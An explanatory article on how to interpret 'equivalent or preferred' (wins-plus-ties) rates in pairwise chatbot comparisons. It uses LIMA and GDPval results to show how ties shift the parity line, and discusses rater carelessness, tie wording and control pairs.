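# How to read and report "equivalent or preferred" rates in pairwise chatbot comparisons

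## What the rate measures, and the study that made it known

Developers often test a new chatbot by showing people two answers to the same prompt, one from the new model and one from a rival, and asking which is better. The "equivalent or preferred" rate is the share of comparisons in which people chose the new model's answer or had no preference. The phrase became known through *LIMA*, a paper that Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta AI and three universities released in May 2023. *LIMA* reported that answers from their model, also named LIMA, "are either equivalent or strictly preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases". Against Google's Bard the figure was 58%, and against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, it was 65%.

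The rival answers date from April 2023, and far stronger systems have since replaced every model in the study, but this form of claim is still in use. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has a row for "GDPval (wins or ties)", with 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the text, OpenAI writes only that GPT‑5.5 "scores 84.9%" on GDPval, so a reader who skips the table won't learn that the number includes ties.

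GDPval compares the work of AI models with that of human professionals. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, 220 of which are public. Gizmodo reported that graders from the same occupations, without knowing which work was the model's, rated it better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work rated better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GDPval now has a successor, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the new model's result on it as a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT‑6 Astra, which readers can interpret only if they know which rate increased.

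### How a pairwise comparison works

A pairwise comparison starts with a prompt, the text a user types. Two systems each write an answer, and a rater reads both and picks the better one. Raters can be crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online), specialists in a field, or other language models. The tested model is the one the claim is about. The baseline is whatever it competes with, which may be another model or, as in GDPval, a person. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. LIMA's 43% and 65% come from comparing the same model, on the same prompts, with different baselines.

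Many studies also let the rater say that neither answer is better. Each comparison then ends in a win for the tested model, a tie or a loss. Write w, t and l for the shares of comparisons that end each way, so that

w + t + l = 1.

The "equivalent or preferred" figure is the tie-inclusive rate, w + t. It equals 1 − l, so readers can work out only the share of losses from it. For LIMA against GPT-4, the rate is 43%, so the losses are 57%. Readers can't tell how the 43% divides between wins and ties. In 100 comparisons, 43 wins and no ties would give the same rate as 3 wins and 40 ties.

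A tie also counts toward both models' rates. Suppose raters give each of two models 30 wins in 100 comparisons and call the remaining 40 ties. Either developer could truthfully advertise a rate of 70%. For the same reason, LIMA's 58% against Bard does not show that LIMA won more often than it lost.

The wording for w + t varies a lot, even within one paper. Besides the phrase in their abstract, Zhou and colleagues use "better-or-equal" responses and responses "at least as good as" Bard's. OpenAI uses "wins or ties".

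The number is easy to misread. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*, a news report on the paper, said that human evaluators preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. That figure is w + t, but the article reports it as w. The headline overstates the result further, since raters preferred GPT-4 in more than half of the comparisons. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, partly blames the abstract, where the 43% "sounds pretty good" because it combines wins and ties. This criticism of the abstract is fair. Zhou and colleagues say plainly in their introduction that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard to LIMA, but they don't say so in the abstract.

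### Why people judge chatbots this way

A program can mark an arithmetic problem against an answer key, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so somebody has to read the responses to judge them. LIMA's test prompts, for example, included a parent asking how to help a bright six-year-old make friends, and a request for a stand-up routine about a Californian power company in the style of George Carlin.

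Automatic measures of text can be very misleading about the quality of a chatbot's answers. Perplexity, a common one, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is normally better. But while training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity rose along with the quality of the answers, as scored by ChatGPT. They instead chose the final version of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

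Raters can also grade each answer by itself. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses such absolute ratings to evaluate answers on several dimensions of quality. The LIMA team did something similar on a small scale, judging 50 of LIMA's answers and rating half of them excellent, 38% a pass and 12% a failure. These grades help show whether an answer is good, which a pairwise result cannot establish because two answers can tie whether both are excellent or both are useless. Pairwise comparison is attractive because raters only have to choose the better of two answers, without keeping a fixed scale from one prompt to the next.

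*MetaAI* questions whether human preference is worth much. It argues that users care whether a chatbot's code meets the specification or whether the chatbot could pass a law exam, and that the LIMA team ran none of the standard benchmarks that would help answer such questions. One commenter replied that human evaluation is probably better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks have design faults. Which of them is right depends on the claim being tested. Asking people is the more direct way to test how they receive a chatbot's advice on parenting, but it is less reliable for testing whether code works, since a rater can easily prefer a program that does not run.

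### Fine-tuning and the hypothesis behind LIMA

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. It learns a great deal about the world this way, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. The second stage turns it into an assistant. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model further until it tends to produce similar answers. In a more expensive method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. By 2023 the leading companies relied on RLHF or closely related methods, and some had gathered millions of human judgments.

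Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how much of the second stage is necessary. They fine-tuned Meta's pretrained model LLaMA, in the version with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. Of these examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing research collection. The team wrote the other 200 themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

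The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it only which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

The preference rates were the main evidence for this hypothesis. If a model given only 1,000 examples in the second stage of training could keep up with commercial products, further second-stage training would seem to add little. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results "strongly" support the hypothesis, but many readers have found that conclusion hasty.

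Later researchers adopted LIMA's "less is more" slogan more than its "equivalent or preferred" rate. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets and found that this beat LIMA's careful selection when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were the judges. *LIMI* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents and gives its main result as a benchmark score, 73.5% against 45.1% for the strongest baseline.

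### The design of the preference study

The test had 300 prompts, 70 of them from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The authors wrote the rest. They split into two groups, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on its own interests or those of friends. They used Group A's prompts for training and development. After removing some problematic prompts from Group B's set, they used the remaining 230 in the test.

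The people who made LIMA also wrote more than three quarters of its test prompts. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left shared habits visible in the data. When the researchers examined 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example in a somewhat related format. As a result, LIMA probably did a little better than it would have on prompts written by strangers. The paper also points to a bias in the other direction, because companies may have tuned some of the baselines on millions of real user prompts.

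The five baselines were Alpaca 65B, DaVinci003, Bard, Anthropic's Claude and GPT-4. The team made Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. The introduction gives LIMA's tie-inclusive rate against Claude as 46%, a figure missing from the abstract.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so the result depends partly on luck. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a second answer to the same prompt can be better or worse. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky draw can make LIMA's answer weak. *LIMIT* (2023) reused the same 300 prompts for other models, with three answers per prompt, and averaged over three rounds of comparison. It also used GPT-4 as the judge and left out ties, so its percentages don't measure the same thing as LIMA's.

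Crowd workers did the main rating. They saw a prompt with two answers and were told to imagine that they had sent the prompt. They could mark answer A as significantly better, answer B as significantly better, or neither as significantly better. The last option is the tie, and the word "significantly" strongly affects the number of ties. According to an appendix to the published version, the answers appeared without names and in random order, and the team kept the workers who agreed most in a screening round.

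The team then repeated all the comparisons with GPT-4 in place of the crowd workers, giving it the same instructions and answers. The overall pattern was similar. GPT-4 was also one of the five baselines, so it judged its own answers in a fifth of these comparisons. The percentages in the abstract come from the human raters.

### Missing details

The paper omits the confidence intervals that readers need to see how far its preference rates might move with a different sample of prompts. Zhou and colleagues did compute 95% intervals for some side experiments, in which ChatGPT graded a smaller model's answers on a scale from 1 to 6. They repeated the headline percentages unchanged, still without intervals, in the abstract of the version that appeared later in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

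Neither the preprint nor the published appendix gives the number of raters per prompt. If one worker judged each pair, then 43% is about 129 verdicts out of 300, and a single careless worker could shift it. With three workers per pair, there would be 900 verdicts, and the team would have had to either pool them or take the majority on each prompt. The two methods can produce different rates from the same votes, and the way a majority rule treats a three-way split (one vote each for win, tie and loss) would change the number of ties.

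The public data release doesn't include the raters' verdicts either. *Dataset for LIMA*, hosted by the research group GAIR, contains 1,030 training items (the 1,000 examples and 30 later dialogues) and the 300 test prompts. Each item has only the text of the conversation and its source. Anyone can give the same prompts to a new model and run a new comparison, but a recount of the original one has to start from the percentages in the paper.

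## Recovering the wins, ties and losses behind the headline

A tie-inclusive rate equals 1 − l, so it measures how often the baseline failed to win. That is sometimes the right measure. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, credits a system with the full dollar value of a GDPval task for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. This makes sense if a client would be equally happy with either piece of work. But most people who read a headline rate want to know which side did better, and for that they usually need the wins and ties separately.

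### LIMA's results in full

Zhou and colleagues printed LIMA's win, tie and loss shares on a bar chart, in whole percentages. *MetaAI* copies the win and loss shares into a short program, and its figures match the chart. Adding the wins to the ties also gives the 43%, 46%, 58% and 65% reported in the text of the LIMA paper.

| Baseline | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | LIMA's tie-inclusive rate | Baseline's tie-inclusive rate |
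|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 47% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 82% |

Raters preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's in 18% of comparisons and GPT-4's more than three times as often. Ties make up more than half of LIMA's 43% "equivalent or preferred" rate. The Decoder counted the whole 43% as wins, which more than doubled LIMA's actual win rate. The same article describes LIMA as "outperforming" Bard 58 percent of the time. That mistake is worse because it reverses the result. Raters preferred Bard's answer in 42% of comparisons and LIMA's in 33%.

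The chart for the repeat of the study, with GPT-4 as the judge, shows how much the headline rate depends on ties. LIMA won 19% of the comparisons with GPT-4's own answers, tied 15% and lost 66%. Its win rate is one point higher than with human raters, but its tie-inclusive rate falls from 43% to 34% because GPT-4 judged fewer pairs to be ties.

### Turning the comparison round

The last column of the table shows what the rival companies could have advertised from the same verdicts. GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA and tied 25%, so its answers were "equivalent or preferred" to LIMA's in 82% of cases. The two rates, 43% and 82%, add up to 125%. The extra 25 points are the ties, which count once for LIMA and once for GPT-4:

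(w + t) + (l + t) = 1 + t.

LIMA's "equivalent or preferred" rate against Bard is 58%, but Bard's rate against LIMA is 67%, so Bard did better. DaVinci003 did worse than LIMA, but OpenAI could still have reported a respectable-sounding 56% for it by the same measure.

### The parity line

People tend to treat 50% as the mark of equality, and with a tie-inclusive rate that is wrong whenever there are ties. If two models are equally good, each wins as often as it loses, so w = l. Putting this into w + t + l = 1 gives

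2w + t = 1, so w = (1 − t)/2,

and adding the ties to the wins gives

w + t = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

The parity line is the tie-inclusive rate that two equally good models would each receive. It is 50% without ties and rises by half a point for every percentage point of ties. Raters judged 25% of the comparisons between LIMA and Bard to be ties, so the parity line is 62.5%. LIMA's tie-inclusive rate of 58% is above half but 4.5 points below parity.

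The distance from the parity line has a simple meaning of its own:

(w + t) − (1 + t)/2 = (w + t/2) − 1/2 = (w − l)/2.

The expression w + t/2 is the half-credit score, one of several ways to count ties, which gives each side half of every tie. So a model's distance from the parity line equals the distance of its half-credit score from 50%. This distance is also half the net preference, w − l (wins minus losses). Against Bard, LIMA has a half-credit score of 33 + 12.5 = 45.5%, 4.5 points below 50%.

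By this measure, LIMA finished 13.5 points above parity against Alpaca and 4.5 above against DaVinci003. It finished 4.5 points below parity against Bard, 15 below against Claude and 19.5 below against GPT-4. The chart gives only whole percentages, so each distance could be off by up to half a point. LIMA therefore trailed Bard by as much as it led DaVinci003. Readers would be unlikely to guess this from the abstract, which reports 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003.

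OpenAI's *GDPval* poster for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, also puts the parity line in the wrong place. It compares "wins + ties" with a "50% parity line" and reports that several models are above it, the best at roughly 74%. A model at 74% would be above true parity unless nearly half of all comparisons were ties, so the conclusion about the best model is probably right. The claim about the others is less secure. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, true parity would be at 60%, and a model at 55% would be above the poster's line even though it lost to the professionals more often than it beat them.

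*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the original paper, avoids this mistake but is generous in describing the best models as approaching parity with experts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%, which means graders preferred the professional's work in 52.4% of comparisons. That rate is below parity whatever the tie share, because the parity line is never below 50%. The gap is 2.4 points if there were no ties and 12.4 points if a fifth of comparisons were ties.

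Patwardhan and colleagues then write that models matched or outperformed the experts "in just over half the tasks", which does not follow from 47.6% of deliverables. Each model had nine graded comparisons per task, so counting by task could give a different result from counting by comparison. They don't explain the discrepancy, and it may be a slip.

### Strict win rates and the opposite error

The strict win rate, w, counts only the wins but keeps the ties in the denominator, so readers who compare it with 50% will underrate the model. If the tie rate is t, two equally good models each have a strict win rate of (1 − t)/2, which is 37.5% with 25% ties. At that tie rate, a model that raters preferred in 40% of comparisons would be slightly better than its rival, which they preferred in 35%.

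OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) reports "wins or ties" and "clear wins" on GDPval in separate rows. Readers can subtract the second from the first to get the ties, then calculate the losses and the parity line.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Tie-inclusive rate | Parity line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
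| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won just under half of its comparisons but lost only 29.1%, so it was about 10 points above parity. The full split supports OpenAI's claim in the announcement that the model "outperforms industry professionals" on these tasks.

The split also shows where the improvement came from. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline rate rose by 32.1 points, 14.3 from wins and 17.8 from ties. More than half of the gain is therefore work that graders rated as good as the professional's, when before they had mostly rated it worse. That is real progress, but a reader who sees only the headline rate could easily think wins rose by twice as much as they did.

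The tie share varies widely among the three models, although the baseline is always the work of professionals. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Each model therefore has its own parity line, so a single line across a chart of several models can't be right for all of them. Tie-inclusive rates can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on the headline rate but by 10.2 points on wins.

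Headline rates can even put two models in the wrong order. In the later announcement of GPT‑5.5, OpenAI lists "wins or ties" of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 and 82.3% for GPT‑5.5 Pro, so Pro looks weaker. If their tie shares were the same as those of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro, respectively, the half-credit scores would be about 74.4% for GPT‑5.5 and 75.3% for Pro. The order reverses when the model with the higher headline rate also has the higher tie share, by more than twice the gap in headline rates.

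### Why a reader can't simply assume a tie share

When the tie share is missing, readers may want to fill in a typical value. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models with many human votes, with a tenth of the pairs above 22.9%. The parity line is 55.7% at the median tie rate and about 61.5% at a tie rate of 22.9%.

Ties are most common between closely matched models, where the position of the parity line matters most. Among such pairs in the same data, the median tie rate rises to 21.1%, which puts the parity line at almost 61%. This is to be expected, since raters find it harder to choose between models of similar quality. A rate of 58% against a close rival is therefore more likely to mean a narrow defeat than a victory. LIMA's results fit this pattern less well, since a quarter of its comparisons with GPT-4 were ties although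 the two models were far apart. The wording of the tie option affects how often raters choose it and may partly explain this.

Tie shares also vary with the question raters answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing automated judges in several languages, includes human comparisons of the same kind on five criteria. For overall quality, ties ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu, so the parity line would be 51% for Hindi and almost 67% for Urdu. For safety, annotators declared ties in 85.5% to 99% of comparisons, presumably because most answers were harmless.

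In English, 96% of safety comparisons were ties, so the parity line, where wins equal losses, is 98%. With that many ties, a developer could report that its model was "equivalent or preferred" on safety in 97% of comparisons even though it lost three times as often as it won.

The method of judging can matter just as much. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines a language model that scores answers one at a time. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. When the same judge compared the two answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%. The parity line would be at about 83% with the first method and 52% with the second. A tie-inclusive rate of 75% would therefore mean more losses than wins with the first method, but far more wins than losses with the second.

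Finally, many chatbot comparisons have a fourth option, "both are bad", which researchers sometimes count as a tie even though no rater meant it that way. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Counting both as ties would nearly double the tie share, to 35.7%, and raise the parity line from about 59% to 68%. Every "both are bad" vote would also count as a success for the tested model.

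*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate judges' questions in oral arguments, has another source of extra ties. When two annotators preferred opposite sides, the researchers counted the disagreement as a tie. This does limited harm to their main score, which gives ties only partial credit. But a tie-inclusive rate would count each of these disagreements as a full success for the tested model, even though one of the two annotators preferred the other side.

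### What careless raters do to the rate

Some raters don't read the answers. A crowd worker who picks at random among win, tie and loss will rate the tested model "equivalent or preferred" two-thirds of the time, however bad the model is.

Now suppose that a share c of all verdicts come from such raters, and that careful raters would have given the model a rate of R. The reported rate is then

(1 − c) × R + c × 2/3.

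If careful raters would have given LIMA 43% against GPT-4, but a fifth of the verdicts were random among the three options, LIMA's measured rate would be 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 66.7, or about 47.7%. Inattention would raise LIMA's rate by almost five points and lower GPT-4's from 82% to about 79%.

The calculation also works backwards. Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how many of their verdicts were random, but if a fifth of those behind the published 43% were, the careful raters' figure must have been about 37%.

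Other kinds of carelessness affect the headline differently. Raters who pick one of the two answers at random, and never choose the tie, give a rate of 50%. If they supplied a fifth of the verdicts, LIMA's 43% would become 44.4%. Raters who always choose "neither", perhaps because it feels safe, give a rate of 100%. The same share of verdicts from them would raise LIMA's rate to 54.4%. Meta could then have reported that LIMA was at least as good as GPT-4 in most cases, but only because of the careless raters.

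The distance from the parity line is harder to distort. Careless raters who favour neither model add equally to wins and losses, or only to ties, so w − l shrinks by the factor 1 − c in all three cases. LIMA's distance from parity against GPT-4 would go from −19.5 points to −15.6. The headline rates differ between the cases because careless raters also change the tie share, which shifts the parity line.

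Noise therefore favours the weaker model by making any real difference look smaller, which gives its developer little reason to pay for better raters. Noise also makes a result near parity ambiguous, since the result could come from two similar models or from raters who couldn't tell them apart.

The same worry applies to automated judges. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Google's Gemini judges whether a system's work wins, ties or loses against the expert's. Gemini agreed with human experts on whether the system had lost in 23 of 32 comparisons. A win or a tie counts as a success and earns the full dollar value of the task, so a judge that picked among the three verdicts at random would give every system a success about two-thirds of the time.

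### Working from the headline alone

Readers often have only one percentage. These steps extract as much information from it as possible, using OpenAI's GDPval figures for GPT‑5.5 (84.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.3%) as examples.

1. **Find out whether the number includes ties.** Phrases such as "at least as good as" or "wins or ties" show that it does. News reports and summaries often drop them, so it is worth checking the original table.

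2. **Subtract the rate from 100% to get the losses.** Graders preferred the professional's work to GPT‑5.5's in 15.1% of comparisons, and to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 32.7%.

3. **See whether the rate is below 50%.** If it is, the tested model lost more often than it won, and no tie share can change that. LIMA's results against Claude and GPT-4 fall into this group.

4. **If the rate is above 50%, double it and subtract 100%.** This gives the break-even tie share, 2R − 1. The tested model won more often than it lost only if the actual tie share is smaller. For GPT‑5.5 the break-even share is 69.8%, far more than graders are likely to have declared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it is 34.6%, which is still well above the 21.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking, so that model probably came out ahead too. For LIMA against Bard it is only 16%, low enough that a careful reader of the abstract would have suspended judgement.

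5. **Ask for what is missing.** The headline can't supply the strict win rate, the tie share or the size of any lead over the baseline. The most useful thing to request is the number of wins, ties and losses, as counts, because the counts also allow a reader to estimate the sampling error. After that come the exact wording of the tie option, the treatment of "both are bad" votes and split decisions, and the checks that the evaluators used to catch careless raters.

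## Finding out what the raters meant by a tie

In a headline, "equivalent" often means only that raters reported no significant difference. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues use it for the cases in which LIMA's crowd workers chose "neither is significantly better". A worker who found GPT-4's answer slightly better had to either exaggerate the difference or choose "neither". The form doesn't define "significantly", so each worker had to decide how large a difference counted.

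*MetaAI*, the critical forum post, makes the same objection. Its author also estimates that if raters had been forced to choose, LIMA would have won 64% of comparisons with Alpaca, 54% with DaVinci003, 45% with Bard, 34% with Claude and 29% with GPT-4. By this estimate, 14 of the 25 percentage points of ties with GPT-4 were narrow losses for LIMA and 11 were narrow wins. The objection to the wording is correct, but the estimates are less certain because they depend on a simple model of how raters decide.

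### A threshold model

Suppose each rater forms an impression of how much better the tested model's answer is than the baseline's. These impressions vary because prompts and tastes differ and people misread things. We assume they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m, which is negative if the baseline is better, and we measure everything in units of its standard deviation. A rater reports a win if the impression is above some threshold c, a loss if it is below −c, and a tie if it falls in between.

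If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

w = Φ(m − c), l = Φ(−m − c) and w + t = Φ(m + c).

The tie-inclusive rate depends only on the sum m + c, so widening the threshold c by 0.1 raises the rate exactly as much as improving the model by 0.1. A reader who sees only this rate can't tell which happened.

LIMA's 33% wins and 42% losses against Bard correspond to m of about −0.12 and c of about 0.32. In the table, m stays at about −0.12 and only the threshold c changes.

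| Threshold c | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | Tie-inclusive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ties) | 45% | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.16 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 52% |
| 0.32 (as in the study) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.64 | 22% | 48% | 30% | 70% |

Every row compares the same answers, and Bard's are slightly better. If the form had required an "overwhelmingly better" answer for a win, Meta might have reported a rate of 70%. Without a tie option, the rate would have been 45%. LIMA's distance from the parity line changes much less, from 4.7 points below it in the first row to 3.9 in the last.

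The model also helps explain why raters declared as many ties with GPT-4 as with Bard. Fitting it separately to each of the five baselines gives thresholds between 0.27 and 0.37, so a fairly constant threshold among raters could explain most of the ties. At a threshold of 0.31, two equally good chatbots would tie 24% of the time, and two as far apart as LIMA and GPT-4 would still tie 21% of the time. Real raters, however, have different thresholds, and some don't compare the answers at all.

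### Where ties come from

A tie can have several causes, and most leave some trace in the data if the evaluators recorded enough of it.

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Both answers are good | "Both good" votes, or high marks when raters grade each answer alone |
| Both answers are bad | "Both bad" votes, or low marks when raters grade each answer alone |
| Different strengths balance out | Ties overall, but clear and opposite preferences on separate criteria such as accuracy and tone |
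| The pair is too hard to judge | Ties concentrated on specialist prompts, and fewer of them among raters who know the field |
| The rater is in a hurry | A few raters with very high tie rates and short working times on every kind of prompt |
| The prompt is too easy to separate the models | The same prompts end in ties whichever models compete |

A plain tie option merges the first two causes, although a customer would care a great deal about the difference. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, which compared chatbots in several European languages. Because a tie could mean that the answers were equally good or equally bad, they added an option for "both answers are not helpful" and another for skipping the question. Raters who can't judge a pair can then skip it instead of choosing a tie.

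In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain tie with two options, "both good" and "both bad". Their raters compared synthetic speech in ten Indian languages, choosing between system A, system B and these two options more than 120,000 times. In one analysis, the researchers needed to know whether A was at least as good as B, so they counted "both good" as a yes and "both bad" as a no. This is stricter than the usual reading of "at least as good" and more useful to a buyer. However, two mediocre recordings don't fit either label, so raters have to rate them too high or too low.

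The last cause in the table, easy prompts, may be the most common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In its data, 30–40% of votes are draws. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 3,000 of these comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35 in 100 comparisons normally end in a draw, about 48 in 100 would on the easiest prompts. Draws were almost equally likely whether the two models' overall ratings were close or far apart. In the same study, several standard rating systems predicted later votes slightly better, by 1–3% in relative terms, when they ignored draws instead of treating them as evidence that two models are equal.

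*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a conflicting result, with more ties between closely matched models. Across pairs of models on the same site, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead was −0.575. The two analyses measure closeness differently, one by overall ratings and the other by head-to-head results, and they may not treat "both bad" votes alike. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflict. Either way, a tie on an easy question is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

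Easy prompts can also raise the headline rate. If Zhou and colleagues had added 100 prompts so simple that every comparison ended in a tie, LIMA's tie-inclusive rate against GPT-4 would have risen from 43% to 57% without any change in the model.

### How the rating format sets the tie rate

AI judges are convenient for studying this, because researchers can give the same judge the same pairs in two formats. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Ties fell from 59.8% when it scored the answers separately to 3.9% when it judged the two answers together.

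Most of the ties that disappeared had hidden real differences between the answers. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the study's reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. It did better where the reference scores were far apart, as we would expect if it was detecting quality rather than guessing.

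Changing the wording of the instructions can change how often judges declare a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, used 102 pairs in which a benchmark had already marked one answer as better. They showed each pair to AI judges in both orders, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to pick a winner only if it had a material advantage. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, declared 1 tie in 204 verdicts with the neutral instructions and 67 with the stricter ones.

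| Qwen2.5-32B's instructions | Picked the better answer | Tie | Picked the worse answer | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Material advantage | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |

A chatbot that had written the worse answer in every pair would have an "equivalent or preferred" rate of 18% under the neutral instructions and 41% under the stricter ones. Evaluators can't correct for wording with a fixed adjustment, because the size of its effect varies between judges. Ties rose only from 3 to 14 with Qwen3.6 and from 12 to 15 with gpt-oss-120b.

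Many AI judges overrate answers that display citations, so evaluators have good reason to tell them to ignore citations and call a tie when the content is equal. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested increasingly strict versions of this instruction. The strictest stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, but strict instructions also turned real differences into ties. In some pairs, both answers reached the same correct final answer, but one had a gap in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs, yet the judges began to call these pairs ties even before the instructions reached their strictest form. The judges still recognised outright errors at least 93% of the time, so a check that used only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem.

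The three researchers distinguish ties between answers with the same content, ties on borderline pairs where people also see little difference, and ties where the rater missed a difference people can see. A tie-inclusive rate counts all of these as successes for the tested model, but only the last kind is clearly a measurement error. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs some pairs whose true relation is known.

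### Control pairs

The food industry has studied this problem for decades using paired preference tests, in which people taste two samples and say which they prefer, often with a "no preference" option. Researchers sometimes serve the same product twice to see how people answer when there is no difference. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were potato chips and the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, and the rest stated a preference between identical chips.

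Moving that option elsewhere on the form made no significant difference, but adding a second or third version of it raised the share to as much as 60%. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans. If the stated preferences divide evenly, raising the tie rate from 30% to 60% by adding options to the form would raise the "equivalent or preferred" rate for each of the two identical samples from 65% to 80%.

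Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people again reported false preferences between identical samples, this time of chips, orange juice and cookies. Somewhat fewer did so when they scored each sample on a scale and the researchers compared the scores. A six-point scale produced fewer false preferences than a nine-point one, which the researchers attribute to its having fewer categories. Coarse scores produce ties in AI judges for the same reason.

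Evaluators can include pairs of identical responses to measure how often their own raters, using their own form, choose a tie when there is no difference. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical samples. The norm varies by product, so a chatbot study can't use the figure for another product, such as potato chips. The paper also warns that an earlier test based on the norm finds too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample. A handful of identical pairs can reveal a broken form or a careless rater, but it is too few to estimate the expected tie rate precisely.

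Copies of a text are easier to recognise than two bowls of the same chips. Usami and colleagues gave AI judges exact duplicates, and in their main experiment none of the judges expressed a preference in any of 102 pairs, under either set of instructions. However, a judge that always declared a tie would also pass this test. Qwen2.5-32B passed it under the strict instructions but called a third of the real differences ties.

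Reworded answers are a harder test than exact duplicates. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that met the same checklist of requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B chose a tie for every exact duplicate of ordinary text but for none of the reworded pairs. In 58 of the 60 reworded pairs, it picked the answer in the same position before and after the researchers swapped the two. The pairs came from only ten artificial tasks, and answers that meet the same checklist may still differ in other ways, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between the results for duplicates and reworded pairs.

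For human raters, an alternative is to include pairs of answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt. One answer may be better than the other, but neither side will have an advantage over many pairs, so the tie rate can be used to calculate the "equivalent or preferred" rate that two equally good models would get with that form and those raters. Evaluators should also include a few pairs with an obvious winner. Raters who call those pairs ties are either not reading the answers or counting very large differences as ties.

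### Checking the ties in a published study

A reader should first check the exact wording of the rating form, which is often in an appendix, to see whether the tie option means "equal", "no preference", "not significantly better" or "can't decide". If the headline uses different words, the raters agreed to the wording on the form. For an AI judge, the reader should check the full prompt, including any advice on when to declare a tie.

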